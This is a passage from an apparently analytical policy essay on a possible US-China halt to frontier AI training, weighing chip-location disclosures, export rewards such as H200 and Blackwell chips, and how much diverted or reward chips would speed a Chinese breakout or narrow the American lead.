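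A harder problem is that China could not take back its side of the trade. If the deal collapsed after the first round, Washington could stop sending chips, but it would still know the locations of 300,000 Chinese ones. Beijing might therefore start by disclosing its largest data centres, which satellites can find anyway. This would carry little risk for China, but it would also be weak evidence of its good faith. The later rounds, covering small and military sites, would test that good faith, but either government could find a reason to stop before reaching them.

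The American offer would also have to be better than what China can get without agreeing to a halt. More H200 licences would be worth little to Beijing, which is already rationing the chip. Washington would need to offer Blackwell chips, which Congress may soon ban from export, or rented computing power, which the US restricted in November.

### Whether the reward would help a breakout

Licensed chips would do little to help a secret training run as long as they stayed in inspected buildings. If China secretly diverted one round's 60,000 H200s, adding them to 46,000 hidden H100s would cut the time needed for the largest run in Epoch AI's estimates from a year to about five months. Unlike with smuggled chips, though, inspectors would know exactly which chips to look for.

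In an open breakout, China would expel the inspectors and use all its chips. Its existing 1.9 million H100-equivalents could in theory finish the same run in about nine days, and adding the 380,000 reward chips would cut that to a little over seven. Real runs would take much longer because nobody could pool all those chips efficiently, but most of the danger would still come from chips already in China.

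The reward would matter more in the race that followed. By the same rough measure as before, a fifth more compute would bring China about a month and a half closer to the American frontier. An extra 880,000 chips, the number Washington had approved by May 2026, would bring it about three months closer. That would be a substantial loss from an American lead of six or seven months, and Washington would want the declarations to be worth it.

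One argument for giving China chips under a halt agreement is that some extra compute would make it better able to punish American cheating, and so readier to trust the deal. In Gan's model, a very weak follower cannot punish cheating by the leader. But the same chips would make a Chinese breakout more dangerous, so the case for supplying them depends on which government Washington thinks is more likely to cheat, and few American officials will think it is their own.

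Washington could offer a safer reward, such as rented computing power in inspected data centres outside China. It could also supply chips for use inside China with the capped connections that Scher and Thiergart suggest, which rule out large training runs. Beijing has reasons to dislike both options. Rented chips are the easiest for Washington to cut off, and in 2025 Beijing discouraged companies from using the H20, which is also better suited to running models than to training them.
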